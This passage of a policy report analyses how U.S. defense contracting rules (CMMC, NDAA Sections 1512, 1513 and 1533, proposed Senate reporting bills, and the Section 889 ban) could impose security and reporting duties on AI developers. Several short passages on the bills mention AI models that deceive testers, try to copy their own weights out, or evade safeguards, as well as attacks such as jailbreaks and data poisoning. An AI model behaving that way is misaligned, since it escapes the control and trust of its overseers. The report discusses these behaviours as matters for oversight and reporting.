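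| Integrator's platform | Its commercial agreement with the integrator, including any clauses that flow down | Every other clause in the integrator's government contract | The developer and the government each have a contract claim only against the integrator |

Suppose the Pentagon has published the testing clause in the DFARS. The research office's agreement includes it only if the parties negotiated it in. The logistics agency's contract includes it if the clause covers commercial services and is on the list. Even then, the agency would have to wait for a new contract or get the developer's consent, because the standard commercial terms allow changes only by written agreement.

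The third purchase has an additional problem because an integrator that trains no models could sign the clause without having to do anything. The clause would reach the developer only if it flowed down to the subcontract, and the Pentagon could not require that for a commercial subcontract unless the clause was on the list.

However, because the testing clause covers all of a company's models, a developer that accepted it in the logistics contract would also have to test the models it sold through other transactions and integrators. A developer that objected to the clause would have a reason to avoid that contract and sell only by those two routes. If a condition covered only the work under one contract, the government would have to secure it separately for each purchase.

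The route also affects what a developer can do if it believes the military is using its model in a way the agreement forbids. Under a FAR contract, the developer must generally keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money, and Tillipman warns that a decision may come months or years after the disputed use. An other transaction agreement could let the developer suspend service immediately, if the Pentagon accepted such a term. If the model runs inside an integrator's platform, the developer may have no direct claim against the government or control of the servers. Ending the agreement is a crude remedy on any route because it withdraws the model completely and cannot undo what has already happened.

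### Do heavy clauses drive AI firms away?

The reforms that make it easier for AI companies to sell to the Pentagon also remove the clauses through which the Pentagon could regulate them. Reformers argue that a strict clause achieves nothing if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign. They say the government must often choose between contracting with a developer on few conditions and not contracting with it, which would leave the military with worse technology and the government with no influence over the company.

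The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument about a different condition. Section 815 of the Senate bill would restrict stock buybacks and dividends at companies with Pentagon procurement contracts. The Chamber, a business lobby, says this would signal to commercial firms that defense work comes with "punitive strings attached" and could push some out of it entirely. The restriction would fall on its members, so it has an interest in predicting the worst. But companies would have a real incentive to leave, especially those that earn most of their money elsewhere.

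The reply is most convincing for the accounting rules. A developer that sells subscriptions at a fixed price has little reason to track its costs the way a shipyard does, and building a second accounting system for one customer is expensive. The reply is weaker for a condition that requires something developers already do or have promised to do, such as hiring outside safety auditors under the September accord. A clause enforcing that promise would add little work, though it would add legal risk under the False Claims Act.

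The Pentagon has signed up several frontier developers under light terms, which fits the reformers' account but doesn't show that the same companies would have refused a few more conditions. Congress could also keep the accounting relief and still enact an AI condition that expressly covers commercial services, other transactions and the developers behind an integrator's platform. Contracting officers could not then avoid the condition by choosing a different type of agreement, although a developer could still refuse to sell.

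## Cybersecurity rules that pass down the supply chain

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires Pentagon contractors and their subcontractors to show that they can protect sensitive but unclassified military information, so it already reaches companies that have never signed a contract with the Pentagon. Its main change was to require outside assessments of many companies whose own statements of compliance the Pentagon had previously accepted. The Pentagon suspended those assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become widespread.

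### Two kinds of information, three levels

A company comes under CMMC if it handles either of two kinds of information, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) defines. The first, federal contract information, is nonpublic information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. A delivery schedule for army trucks would normally qualify, but the details needed to process a payment would not.

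Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. The government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to restrict its handling. Technical drawings of a fighter jet part are a typical example. Classified information falls outside CMMC and has its own, stricter rules.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses |
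|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or, if the CUI is defense-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The 110 requirements come from a standard by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They include staff training, two-factor authentication and risk monitoring, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. The 24 additional requirements at Level 3 are meant to stop skilled, persistent attackers, such as foreign intelligence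 services.

The first two levels of CMMC added a way to check compliance but very little to what companies already had to do. Contractors have had to meet the 15 requirements in Level 1 since 2016, and a separate DFARS clause on safeguarding defense information already imposed the 110 in Level 2.

### From a required level to a condition of award

The office that needs the product or service chooses the required cybersecurity level based on the sensitivity of the information involved. The contracting officer puts that level in the solicitation, and a bidder must reach it by the time of award to win the contract. The DFARS clause that makes this possible, 252.204-7021, took effect on November 10, 2025.

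The Pentagon planned to phase in the requirements over three years, with each phase starting on November 10:

- Phase 1, in 2025, introduced self-assessments.
- Phase 2, in 2026, would have required many companies with CUI to get an outside assessment.
- Phase 3, in 2027, would have introduced the government's Level 3 assessments.
- Phase 4, in 2028, would have applied CMMC to all covered contracts.

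On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* reports that Phases 3 and 4 are also on hold. Some program offices had already started to ask for outside assessments. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, contracting officers had to remove these requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. Self-assessments and some government assessments continue, and the safeguarding clause remains in force.

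A task force then had 60 days to review the program. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that it received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totaling over 10,000 pages. In late October, the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

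The suspension did not change the rule itself. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* quotes the text still in the DFARS in September. Until November 9, 2028, the clause goes into a contract if the program office decides that a CMMC level is necessary. After that date, it goes in whenever the contractor's own systems will handle either kind of information. The Pentagon spent almost six years turning an instruction in the 2020 NDAA into a working clause, then suspended its main way of checking compliance with two memos. Officials could do this without a new law because Congress had ordered a framework for contractor cybersecurity but largely let the Pentagon decide how to check compliance.

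### Where the duty stops

CMMC requirements pass down the supply chain with the information they protect. A subcontractor that receives only federal contract information needs Level 1. One that receives CUI needs at least Level 2, with an outside assessment if the prime contractor's contract requires one. The prime must make sure the subcontractor has the right status before giving it the work, and the subcontractor must do the same for its own subcontractors.

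Suppose a shipbuilder sends pump drawings marked as CUI to a machine shop. The shop gives a trucking company the delivery schedule but not the drawings, and buys ordinary bolts from a catalog. The machine shop needs CMMC Level 2 and the trucking company needs Level 1. The bolt supplier needs neither because it receives no protected information, and it would be exempt anyway because CMMC does not apply to contracts or subcontracts solely for off-the-shelf items.

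The exemption does not cover commercial services in general, so a developer that sells subscriptions to the Pentagon could need a CMMC level if its systems handle the military's information.

CSIS found that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work does not currently involve CUI, because the primes are unsure whether they will need to share some later. The Pentagon makes this worse by marking CUI inconsistently. A prime that cannot tell which documents count as CUI has good reason to demand Level 2 from all its subcontractors.

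### A separate environment for an AI laboratory

CMMC's requirements attach to information, so they apply to particular computer systems and the people who use them. An assessment covers the systems that store, process or transmit the information, along with those that protect them, such as the service that checks passwords. A company can therefore build a separate environment, often called an enclave, for its government work and leave its other systems unchanged. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors, set up an enclave for its own CUI in a version of Microsoft's cloud for government work, which it describes as extremely expensive.

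An AI laboratory could also keep CUI inside an enclave. Suppose the Air Force hires a frontier developer, under an ordinary DFARS contract at Level 2, to adapt its model for aircraft maintenance. The Air Force sends 50,000 repair records marked as CUI. The developer rents space in a government cloud for the enclave, gives 40 engineers separate accounts and laptops, and copies its finished model into the enclave. The engineers train the model further on the repair records there, and Air Force mechanics use the resulting model while the records stay in the enclave.

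The assessors would examine the enclave, the engineers' equipment and the tools that protect both. They would have no reason to look at the computers the developer used to train the original model, the more powerful model it is training now, or the chatbot it sells to the public.

The original model's weights would not normally be CUI. As GAO explains, the definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created for the government. So one copy of the weights could be in the enclave, under all 110 requirements, while an identical copy on the research computers has only the protection the developer chooses, and a thief would presumably target that copy. The developer would be wise to keep the version trained on repair records in the enclave, because that version was made for the government and models sometimes memorize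 their training data.

The separation takes some discipline. If an engineer pastes a repair record into a bug report on the developer's ordinary network, that network now holds CUI and may need to meet the same standard. The developer would have a similar problem if it used the records to improve its public model. CMMC can therefore affect how a developer handles military data, but it has almost no effect on how the developer builds its models.

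CMMC can also affect developers that don't work for the Pentagon. If engineers at the machine shop want to ask a chatbot about the pump drawings, the shop must use a cloud service that meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security standard or an equivalent. Developers that want defense contractors as customers therefore have a reason to offer such a service, though they can make it a separate product and leave the public chatbot unchanged.

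The testing clause would be much harder to avoid in this way, because it covers every model a company trains, wherever the company keeps it. In Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA, Congress ordered that CMMC-style security be extended to AI, including model weights (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

For now, CMMC probably has little effect on the main frontier AI deals. Anthropic's 2025 deal was an other transaction agreement, so the DFARS clause would apply only if the parties had written it in. The May 2026 agreements put AI on classified networks, which CMMC does not cover.

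### When a false score becomes fraud

After a self-assessment, a company enters its result in a Pentagon database and a senior official affirms that the company complies. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that this affirmation is a representation to the government. If it is false, the company may be liable under the False Claims Act each time it sends an invoice.

The government or a whistleblower must prove that the company made a false statement and either knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The statement must also be material, which means roughly that it could influence the government's decision to pay. Poor security, an honest mistake, or a successful hack is not enough on its own, but a company can be liable even if nothing was stolen from it.

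The defense contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in a settlement in March 2025. It had reported a score of 104 on the NIST cybersecurity requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure for almost a year, after the government had served it with a subpoena.

In May, Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the cybersecurity firm Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle Justice Department allegations that Raytheon had done unclassified work for 29 defense contracts and subcontracts on an internal system that lacked the required protections. A former director of engineering who brought the case as a whistleblower received about $1.5 million of the settlement.

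A research affiliate of Georgia Tech paid $875,000 in September to settle the third case. The government alleged that one laboratory had gone without antivirus software and that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Georgia Tech had argued that the research involved no confidential information and did not need the protections. The settlement included no finding of liability, but it suggests that a company using an enclave should report a score for the systems that hold the protected information.

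A contractor can also argue that the requirement was not material. The Supreme Court has said that if the government pays a claim in full knowing that the company broke a rule, this is strong evidence that the rule did not matter to payment. Defense contractors can point to years of official reports about poor compliance across their industry, but knowledge of an industry's failings is weaker evidence than knowledge of the particular company's.

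The False Claims Act could enforce the testing clause in the same way if the clause were precise enough. A court can determine whether a company uses two-factor authentication on a system, and therefore whether its report was false. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to test models "responsibly". If the clause named the tests, the models and the dates, a whistleblower inside a laboratory could report a specific violation.

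It is less clear how well the threat of a lawsuit deters false reporting. Byte Back argues that the suspension makes self-reported scores more important, since they could become the main evidence in a fraud investigation. The Cyber AB says that self-assessment has failed even with the act in force. It has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but it also admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigor. It attributes this partly to a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report problems to their managers may be reporting their own shortcomings.

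### Thirteen years after the first clause

The Pentagon first put a safeguarding clause in the DFARS in 2013. It later broadened the clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 requirements. But in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently protecting CUI, and CSIS reports that a 2022 review of ten research contractors found violations at all ten.

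Companies began to earn Level 2 certificates from outside assessors in early 2025, more than seven years after the deadline for meeting the requirements. By August 2026, about 2,000 companies had one, according to The Cyber AB. That was less than 3 percent of the roughly 76,600 companies that the Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated would eventually need one. The certificates are still an achievement, because an outsider has examined each company's security, but they do not show how many thefts the program has prevented.

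The number of assessors was one bottleneck. At the end of 2025 there were 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. To assess 76,600 companies every three years, 110 firms would each have to complete about 230 assessments a year, or more than four a week. The phased schedule would have spread out early demand, and The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

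GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Pentagon officials said they could waive assessments where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. When the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 four months later, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The suspension could make the shortage worse, because it takes away much of the assessors' paid work.

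A testing regime for frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies, so it would not need thousands of assessors. But the assessors would have to be able to judge the most capable models, and many people who can do that already work for the developers.

The Pentagon also still enforces the 2020 version of the 110 requirements, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. GAO reports that updating the training and exam materials alone could take up to a year after the new rules are final. Davies complained more broadly that a check at a single point in time is weak evidence of security afterwards. Both problems would be more serious for AI, where a three-year certificate could outlast several generations of models.

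Estimates of compliance costs vary widely, mainly because they include different costs. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment, including its own preparation and roughly $31,000 for the assessment firm. That figure assumes the company already meets the 110 requirements. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) puts the total cost at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

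By the SBA's figures, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. The suspension does not remove that part, because companies with CUI must still meet the 110 requirements. Many should have paid for much of it years ago. The cost can still be a real obstacle for a small company seeking its first defense contract, which may have to pay before it knows whether it will win one. It would be a minor expense for a frontier developer. The SBA's higher figure is about 0.3 percent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the 2025 AI agreements, although a large laboratory's enclave would cost more than a small manufacturer's.

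There is much less evidence on how many small firms have left. The Pentagon justified the suspension partly by saying that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defense work, and the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites SBA reports as confirmation. But the SBA's announcement gives no number and says only that many firms had left or considered leaving. In testimony to the House Small Business Committee, Schwartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis showing that the number of defense contractors has fallen significantly since 2010. That decline began a decade before CMMC existed, so the program cannot explain all of it.

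However, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, either had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it after the suspension. Companies that had given up on defense work would be unlikely to answer such a survey.

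## Security and reporting conditions written for AI developers

CMMC protects the military's information, so it does little for a developer's own model weights. Congress addressed that gap in Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA, which orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and make its contractors follow them. Two Senate bills would make developers report security breaches and dangerous behavior by their models.

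### What Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for any AI system the Pentagon acquires (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The framework also covers "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying the system, including its source code, weights, training data, details of the methods used to develop it, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy. The idea for the framework came from the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the act, as Friedman reported in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (2025).

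The requirements would apply to any company with "a contract or other agreement" under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system for the Pentagon. The phrase "other agreement" probably includes other transactions, which most procurement laws do not cover.

The framework must deal with counterfeit parts, poisoned data (training data that an attacker has altered to make the model misbehave), tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It must also deal with insider threats, but the text mentions only those from the Pentagon's own workforce. Congress did not mention vetting developers' engineers, but the framework could still require it, because the list is not exhaustive and employees are an obvious theft risk.

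The standards must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. The strictest must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence and commanding troops. That could be a big change for a laboratory where many researchers use the weights every day.

However, the Pentagon must also consider the drawbacks of its requirements, including slower AI development, and it has a lot of room to decide how to balance these. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect it to favor speed. They point to a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon could follow the letter of Section 1513 and still put very few models at the strictest level.

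### From a framework to a contract clause

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" so that contractors must follow the framework. It sets no deadline for the framework or the amendment, though the framework must include its own timetable. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the Pentagon owed Congress a progress update. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish that update, so the public may not learn whether it met the deadline. In July, Basumallik and colleagues treated the framework as still to come.

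Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, on existing programs such as CMMC. With CMMC's outside assessments suspended, it is unclear who would check a developer's security. Section 1513 does not require an outside assessor, so the Pentagon could let developers assess themselves, but it would then have little protection against a company that overrated its own defenses.

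Officials would also have to close some legal gaps before a clause could bind most frontier developers. Section 1513 mentions the risks of using commercial software but does not expressly override the usual exemption for commercial purchases, so officials would probably have to determine in writing that the exemption should not apply and add the clause to the list for commercial contracts.

A DFARS clause would not automatically apply to other transactions either. The Pentagon could solve this by ordering its officials to negotiate equivalent terms, which would seem to count as "other similar action".

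A developer that sells through an integrator, as Anthropic did through Palantir, would have a duty under Section 1513 for that work only if the clause flowed down to it.

### How far the duty would reach inside a laboratory

Suppose a developer sells Model A to the Pentagon and the public. It is also training Model B, a more capable model that nobody has bought yet.

Unlike CMMC, Section 1513 defines what it covers by the system the Pentagon acquires, and it lists the system's weights as a component. The most natural reading is that the weights, and the code and data that produced them, need protection wherever the developer keeps them.

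Securing only the copy of a model that the Pentagon uses would leave the model exposed to theft and tampering elsewhere. A thief could take the same model from the developer's research computers, and an attacker who corrupts the original weights before the developer copies them also corrupts the Pentagon's version. A developer might argue that the requirements should cover only the Pentagon's copy because they must be "narrowly tailored", but these risks make that argument weak.

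Model B's weights would not be covered until the Pentagon acquired the model, even though they would probably be the more attractive target. Model B would get some protection if both models shared code and a data center. But a developer could keep Model B on separate computers with weaker security, and could keep its most capable models for internal use indefinitely.

Section 1513 reaches further into a developer's work than CMMC does, because it covers how the developer builds and stores the product it sells to the Pentagon. It doesn't cover the developer's whole business, which the testing clause would.

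### Sections 1512 and 1533 bind the Pentagon

Two neighboring sections address the same risks but impose requirements only on the Pentagon. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security, also by June 16, 2026 (180 days after enactment). The policy must address threats such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). The Pentagon also had to send Congress a report by August 31 on the gaps in its security and any new powers it needed to fill them.

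Section 1533 concerns whether the models work well enough to use. It called for a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to write a standard framework for assessing models, covering tests, performance standards and model documentation. The deadline for forming the team was June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

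A developer cannot breach either section, but it could lose a sale if its model failed an assessment, or have to provide more documents to win a contract. The team must also write guidelines for future purchases, which contracting officers could turn into contract terms.

Basumallik and colleagues criticize Section 1533 for its slow schedule, since developers release new frontier models many times a year. They also point out that a system must have at least 500 Pentagon users a year to count as "major", and that systems used only for research or testing do not count. A very capable model used by 50 intelligence analysts could therefore escape the required assessment, though it might matter more than a chatbot that thousands of clerks use to write emails.

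In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. That deadline fell about eight months before the assessment framework is due. If the Pentagon signs long agreements before the framework is finished, it may have to renegotiate them to add whatever the team recommends.

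The Pentagon's progress is hard to follow from outside. The act also required it to set up, by April 1, a committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence, but did not require it to tell anyone whether it had done so. According to the same commentary, no public document showed by the end of June whether the committee had been set up.

### Proposals for 2027

The main proposals differ in whether they would bind developers at all:

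| Proposal | Who must act | Main duty | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House AI incident program | The Pentagon | Collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and respond to them | None on developers | In the House committee's defense bill; not law |
| Senate committee's AI provisions | Mainly the Pentagon | Keep a central record of incidents and set security standards for AI agents | None on developers for these duties | In the committee's defense bill; not law |
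| Jackson amendment | The Pentagon | Issue voluntary guidance on insider threats | None | Offered in the House in June; not law |
| Gillibrand bill | Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon | Report security incidents and concerning model behavior | No special penalty; ordinary contract remedies | Introduced in the Senate in June; not law |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more | Disclose security practices, certify them and report incidents | A false certification could lead to a False Claims Act suit | Introduced in the Senate in October; not law |

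The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to pass. In November, industry groups were still lobbying to add an unrelated cybersecurity measure to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

A draft that the U.S. House of Representatives published in May includes an incident program. It defines incidents broadly, covering, for example, an AI system that operates outside its approved limits and near misses that could have caused significant harm. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before it continued to use the system.

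Contractors and subcontractors could report problems through a protected channel, and the Pentagon could not punish them for reports made in good faith. The draft also states that the Pentagon "shall require" prompt reporting, but it does not specify who must report. Officials might use that language to write a reporting duty into contracts. However, the program covers only incidents that arise within the Pentagon, so a developer would probably not have to report model misbehavior it found in its own laboratory.

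The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill describes the central record of incidents as part of a wider review process for autonomous weapons and AI. The bill would also help small and nontraditional contractors pay for CMMC certification. One provision, however, would restrict developers directly. According to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*, it would bar contractors from using the Pentagon's information to train commercial products. A developer could comply by keeping military data out of its public models, without changing how it builds them.

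Representative Ronny Jackson proposed an amendment that would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, limiting access and detecting espionage (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It states that contractors would not have to adopt any of this advice. Another amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would create an AI "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what an AI system contains. If researchers found a flaw in a piece of software, the Pentagon could use the list to quickly find which of its systems relied on that software.

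### The two Senate bills that would bind developers

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would mostly limit how the military uses AI. But Section 5 would require a reporting clause in every Pentagon agreement with a supplier of frontier models. New agreements would need the clause starting 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. Developers with existing agreements might have to consent to the change.

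A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft of its weights, the poisoning of its training data, or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The developer would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, a marked increase in hacking ability, and automated research toward more powerful AI.

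The clause would cover incidents involving any model "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided by the contractor". Some types of incident would have to be reported only if they concerned the model the Pentagon uses, but theft of weights and worrying behavior would have to be reported for any of these models. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to report if Model B began to deceive its testers, even if it never planned to sell Model B to anyone. This would make the clause an enterprise-wide condition like the testing clause, though a milder one, because a company would have to report the incidents it found but would not have to search for them.

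The bill that Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced in October has the same deadlines for reporting incidents but also requires regular disclosure. According to Vincent, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would have to describe their security practices and disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted, then certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

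The bill would pair these reports with voluntary security guidance, so a company that gave too many employees access to its weights could comply by accurately reporting this. The Pentagon would at least know about the problem and could buy elsewhere, but the reporting rules alone would not make the company fix it. Section 1513 could supply the missing standards if the Pentagon finished its framework, and the reports would help show whether companies met them.

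The $100 million threshold could also matter a lot, depending on how the final law counts a contract's value. The four agreements of 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, but a ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may pay. If the law counted only money already committed, a developer might stay below the threshold for years.

Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting requirement as part of the NDAA. The requirement would have a much better chance of becoming law in the final act than as a separate bill.

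### Why use defense contracts to raise safety standards?

Banks told Vincent that foreign adversaries are trying to steal American AI and that the Pentagon needs enough visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Both concerns give the Pentagon an ordinary buyer's reason to ask questions. The military needs to know, for example, if a foreign government has stolen or corrupted a model that helps plan military operations.

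This also makes the conditions easier to defend in court than a general safety rule, at least for the models that the Pentagon buys.

Security conditions may also help people outside the military. Crowell & Moring expects Section 1513 to significantly affect security standards in the general market, because the Pentagon buys so much. The effect could be especially strong for frontier AI, because when a developer protects a set of weights for the Pentagon, that protection benefits everyone, as long as the developer doesn't keep less secure copies.

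A further argument, a political one, is that Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year while general AI bills have stalled, so it is better to place a condition on the main suppliers now than to wait for a law that covers everyone. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA.

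### Objections

The most obvious objection is that much of what Congress has proposed is voluntary. Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that security methods for AI are still immature and that a rigid rule might soon be out of date. That is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but it is much less convincing against a duty to report stolen weights, which will still make sense when the technology changes.

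Secrecy is a harder problem. Under Gillibrand's June bill, reports would go to several Pentagon offices, and to other federal agencies only if the Secretary of Defense chose to share them. The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees within seven days. The public would not see the reports, for good reason, since publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But hospitals and banks may use the same model as the military, and the bill would not require anyone to warn them. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring public summaries once the danger had passed.

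The Senate bill also gives developers a reason not to be candid. A copy of every report would go to the contracting officer, who may help decide whether the company gets more work. A company with a borderline case might persuade itself that the behavior was not "material". The House program handles this better because it forbids the Pentagon from taking adverse contract action solely because of a good-faith report. Combining that protection with the Senate bill's mandatory deadlines would probably produce more honest reports than either would alone.

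The Pentagon also has a conflict of interest. It wants the best models quickly, and a strict security rule could delay them or drive a supplier away. The House draft would create a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models alongside the incident program. A civilian regulator could also prioritize speed, but it would not rely on the companies it regulates to support military operations.

Finally, these conditions would apply only to suppliers, so a developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would have no duty to report, however dangerous its models were. The Pentagon could also end a developer's duties by refusing to buy from it. For example, it left Anthropic out of the classified agreements of May 2026, so the government would learn nothing about one of the country's leading AI laboratories from a reporting clause in those agreements.

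## Bans that cover a contractor's whole business

If a developer kept its most capable model on separate computers and never sold it to the Pentagon, CMMC and Section 1513 would impose no requirements on that model. Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA is harder to avoid this way because it bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese equipment anywhere in their business. It covers about as much of a company's business as Executive Order 11246 did, but only Congress can repeal it.

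### Part A and Part B

Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* reproduces the statute. Part A, which took effect in August 2019, forbids agencies to buy anything that relies on covered equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua. Part B, which took effect a year later, forbids them to sign, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses such equipment itself. Both parts apply to every executive agency, not just the Pentagon.

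Suppose a company sells the Army desks that contain no electronics. The desks comply with Part A, but if the company uses a Huawei router in a warehouse that serves only private customers, Part B makes it ineligible for the Army's next contract. The standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), applies Part B "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract".

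The usual exemptions for commercial sellers do not apply. The interim rule that put Part B into effect, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08* (2020), covers commercial products, off-the-shelf items and even the smallest purchases.

Three definitions determine how strict the ban is in practice:

- **Covered equipment** includes any telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua counts only if it serves public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or another national security purpose. The companies' subsidiaries and affiliates count too, as do services that use the equipment. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.
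- A **substantial or essential component** is any component necessary for a piece of equipment, a system or a service to work properly. This is a much lower bar than the words suggest. A cheap router qualifies if an office needs it to get online.
- A **reasonable inquiry** is a search for information the company already has about who made its equipment. The company does not have to carry out an audit or hire anyone else to do one.

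Before winning a contract, a company must state whether it uses covered equipment. If a reasonable inquiry finds none, the company may answer that it does not, even if the inquiry missed a Huawei switch.

### Where the ban stops

Part B binds only the company that signs the contract. Congress barred agencies from contracting with users of the equipment, and the FAR Council reasoned that agencies do not contract with subcontractors. The clause therefore requires contractors to pass Part A and its reporting duty down to their subcontractors, but not Part B. A subcontractor that makes parts for a fighter jet could use Huawei equipment throughout its office, as long as it put none into the parts.

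A supplier's use of Huawei equipment can still affect the prime contractor. If the prime uses a supplier's online service that depends on this equipment, the prime may be using the equipment too. The interim rule directs companies to examine such relationships.

The ban also applies only to the legal entity that contracts with the government. In 2020 the FAR Council considered extending Part B to a contractor's domestic parents, subsidiaries and affiliates by August 2021. As of March 2026, the clause did not include this extension. One company in a group can therefore use Huawei equipment while another sells to the government, as long as the seller does not use the equipment itself.

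Congress made two exceptions, one for equipment that cannot route users' data or make it visible, and one for services that connect to another company's facilities, such as roaming and backhaul (the links between a local network and the core of a phone network). Under the FAR Council's narrow reading, the second exception lets an agency buy such a service but does not protect a contractor that uses one. A contractor could therefore have a problem if its internet provider sends its traffic over Huawei backhaul.

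### Who got a waiver

Until August 2022, the head of an agency could give a company a one-time waiver from Part B. The company had to justify the extra time, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan to remove it. The agency then had to consult intelligence officials and notify Congress. The FAR Council expected the process to take at least a few weeks and told agencies that they could reasonably choose another bidder instead.

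The Director of National Intelligence can also grant waivers, and the statute sets no end date for this power. The Pentagon needed one because the ban, written to stop Chinese espionage, also impeded purchases of everyday goods. It received a temporary waiver in August 2020, the month Part B took effect, and then an extension to September 2022, both for "low-risk, high-volume items", according to Inside Defense. These included food, clothing and transportation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022).

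The problem was worst abroad. According to InterAction, an alliance of aid groups, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) estimated that nearly 70 percent of its missions relied on communications providers that used prohibited technology. USAID obtained waivers, but an adviser to aid groups complained in Devex's *Section 889 US Chinese telecoms clause causing chaos for NGOs* that the waivers were limited and hard to navigate.

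Waivers also did not carry over to other agencies. PubKGroup describes a company that admitted to using covered equipment when it bid for a government-wide services contract. The agency disqualified the company, and GAO, which also hears complaints from losing bidders, rejected its argument that its USAID waiver should protect it.

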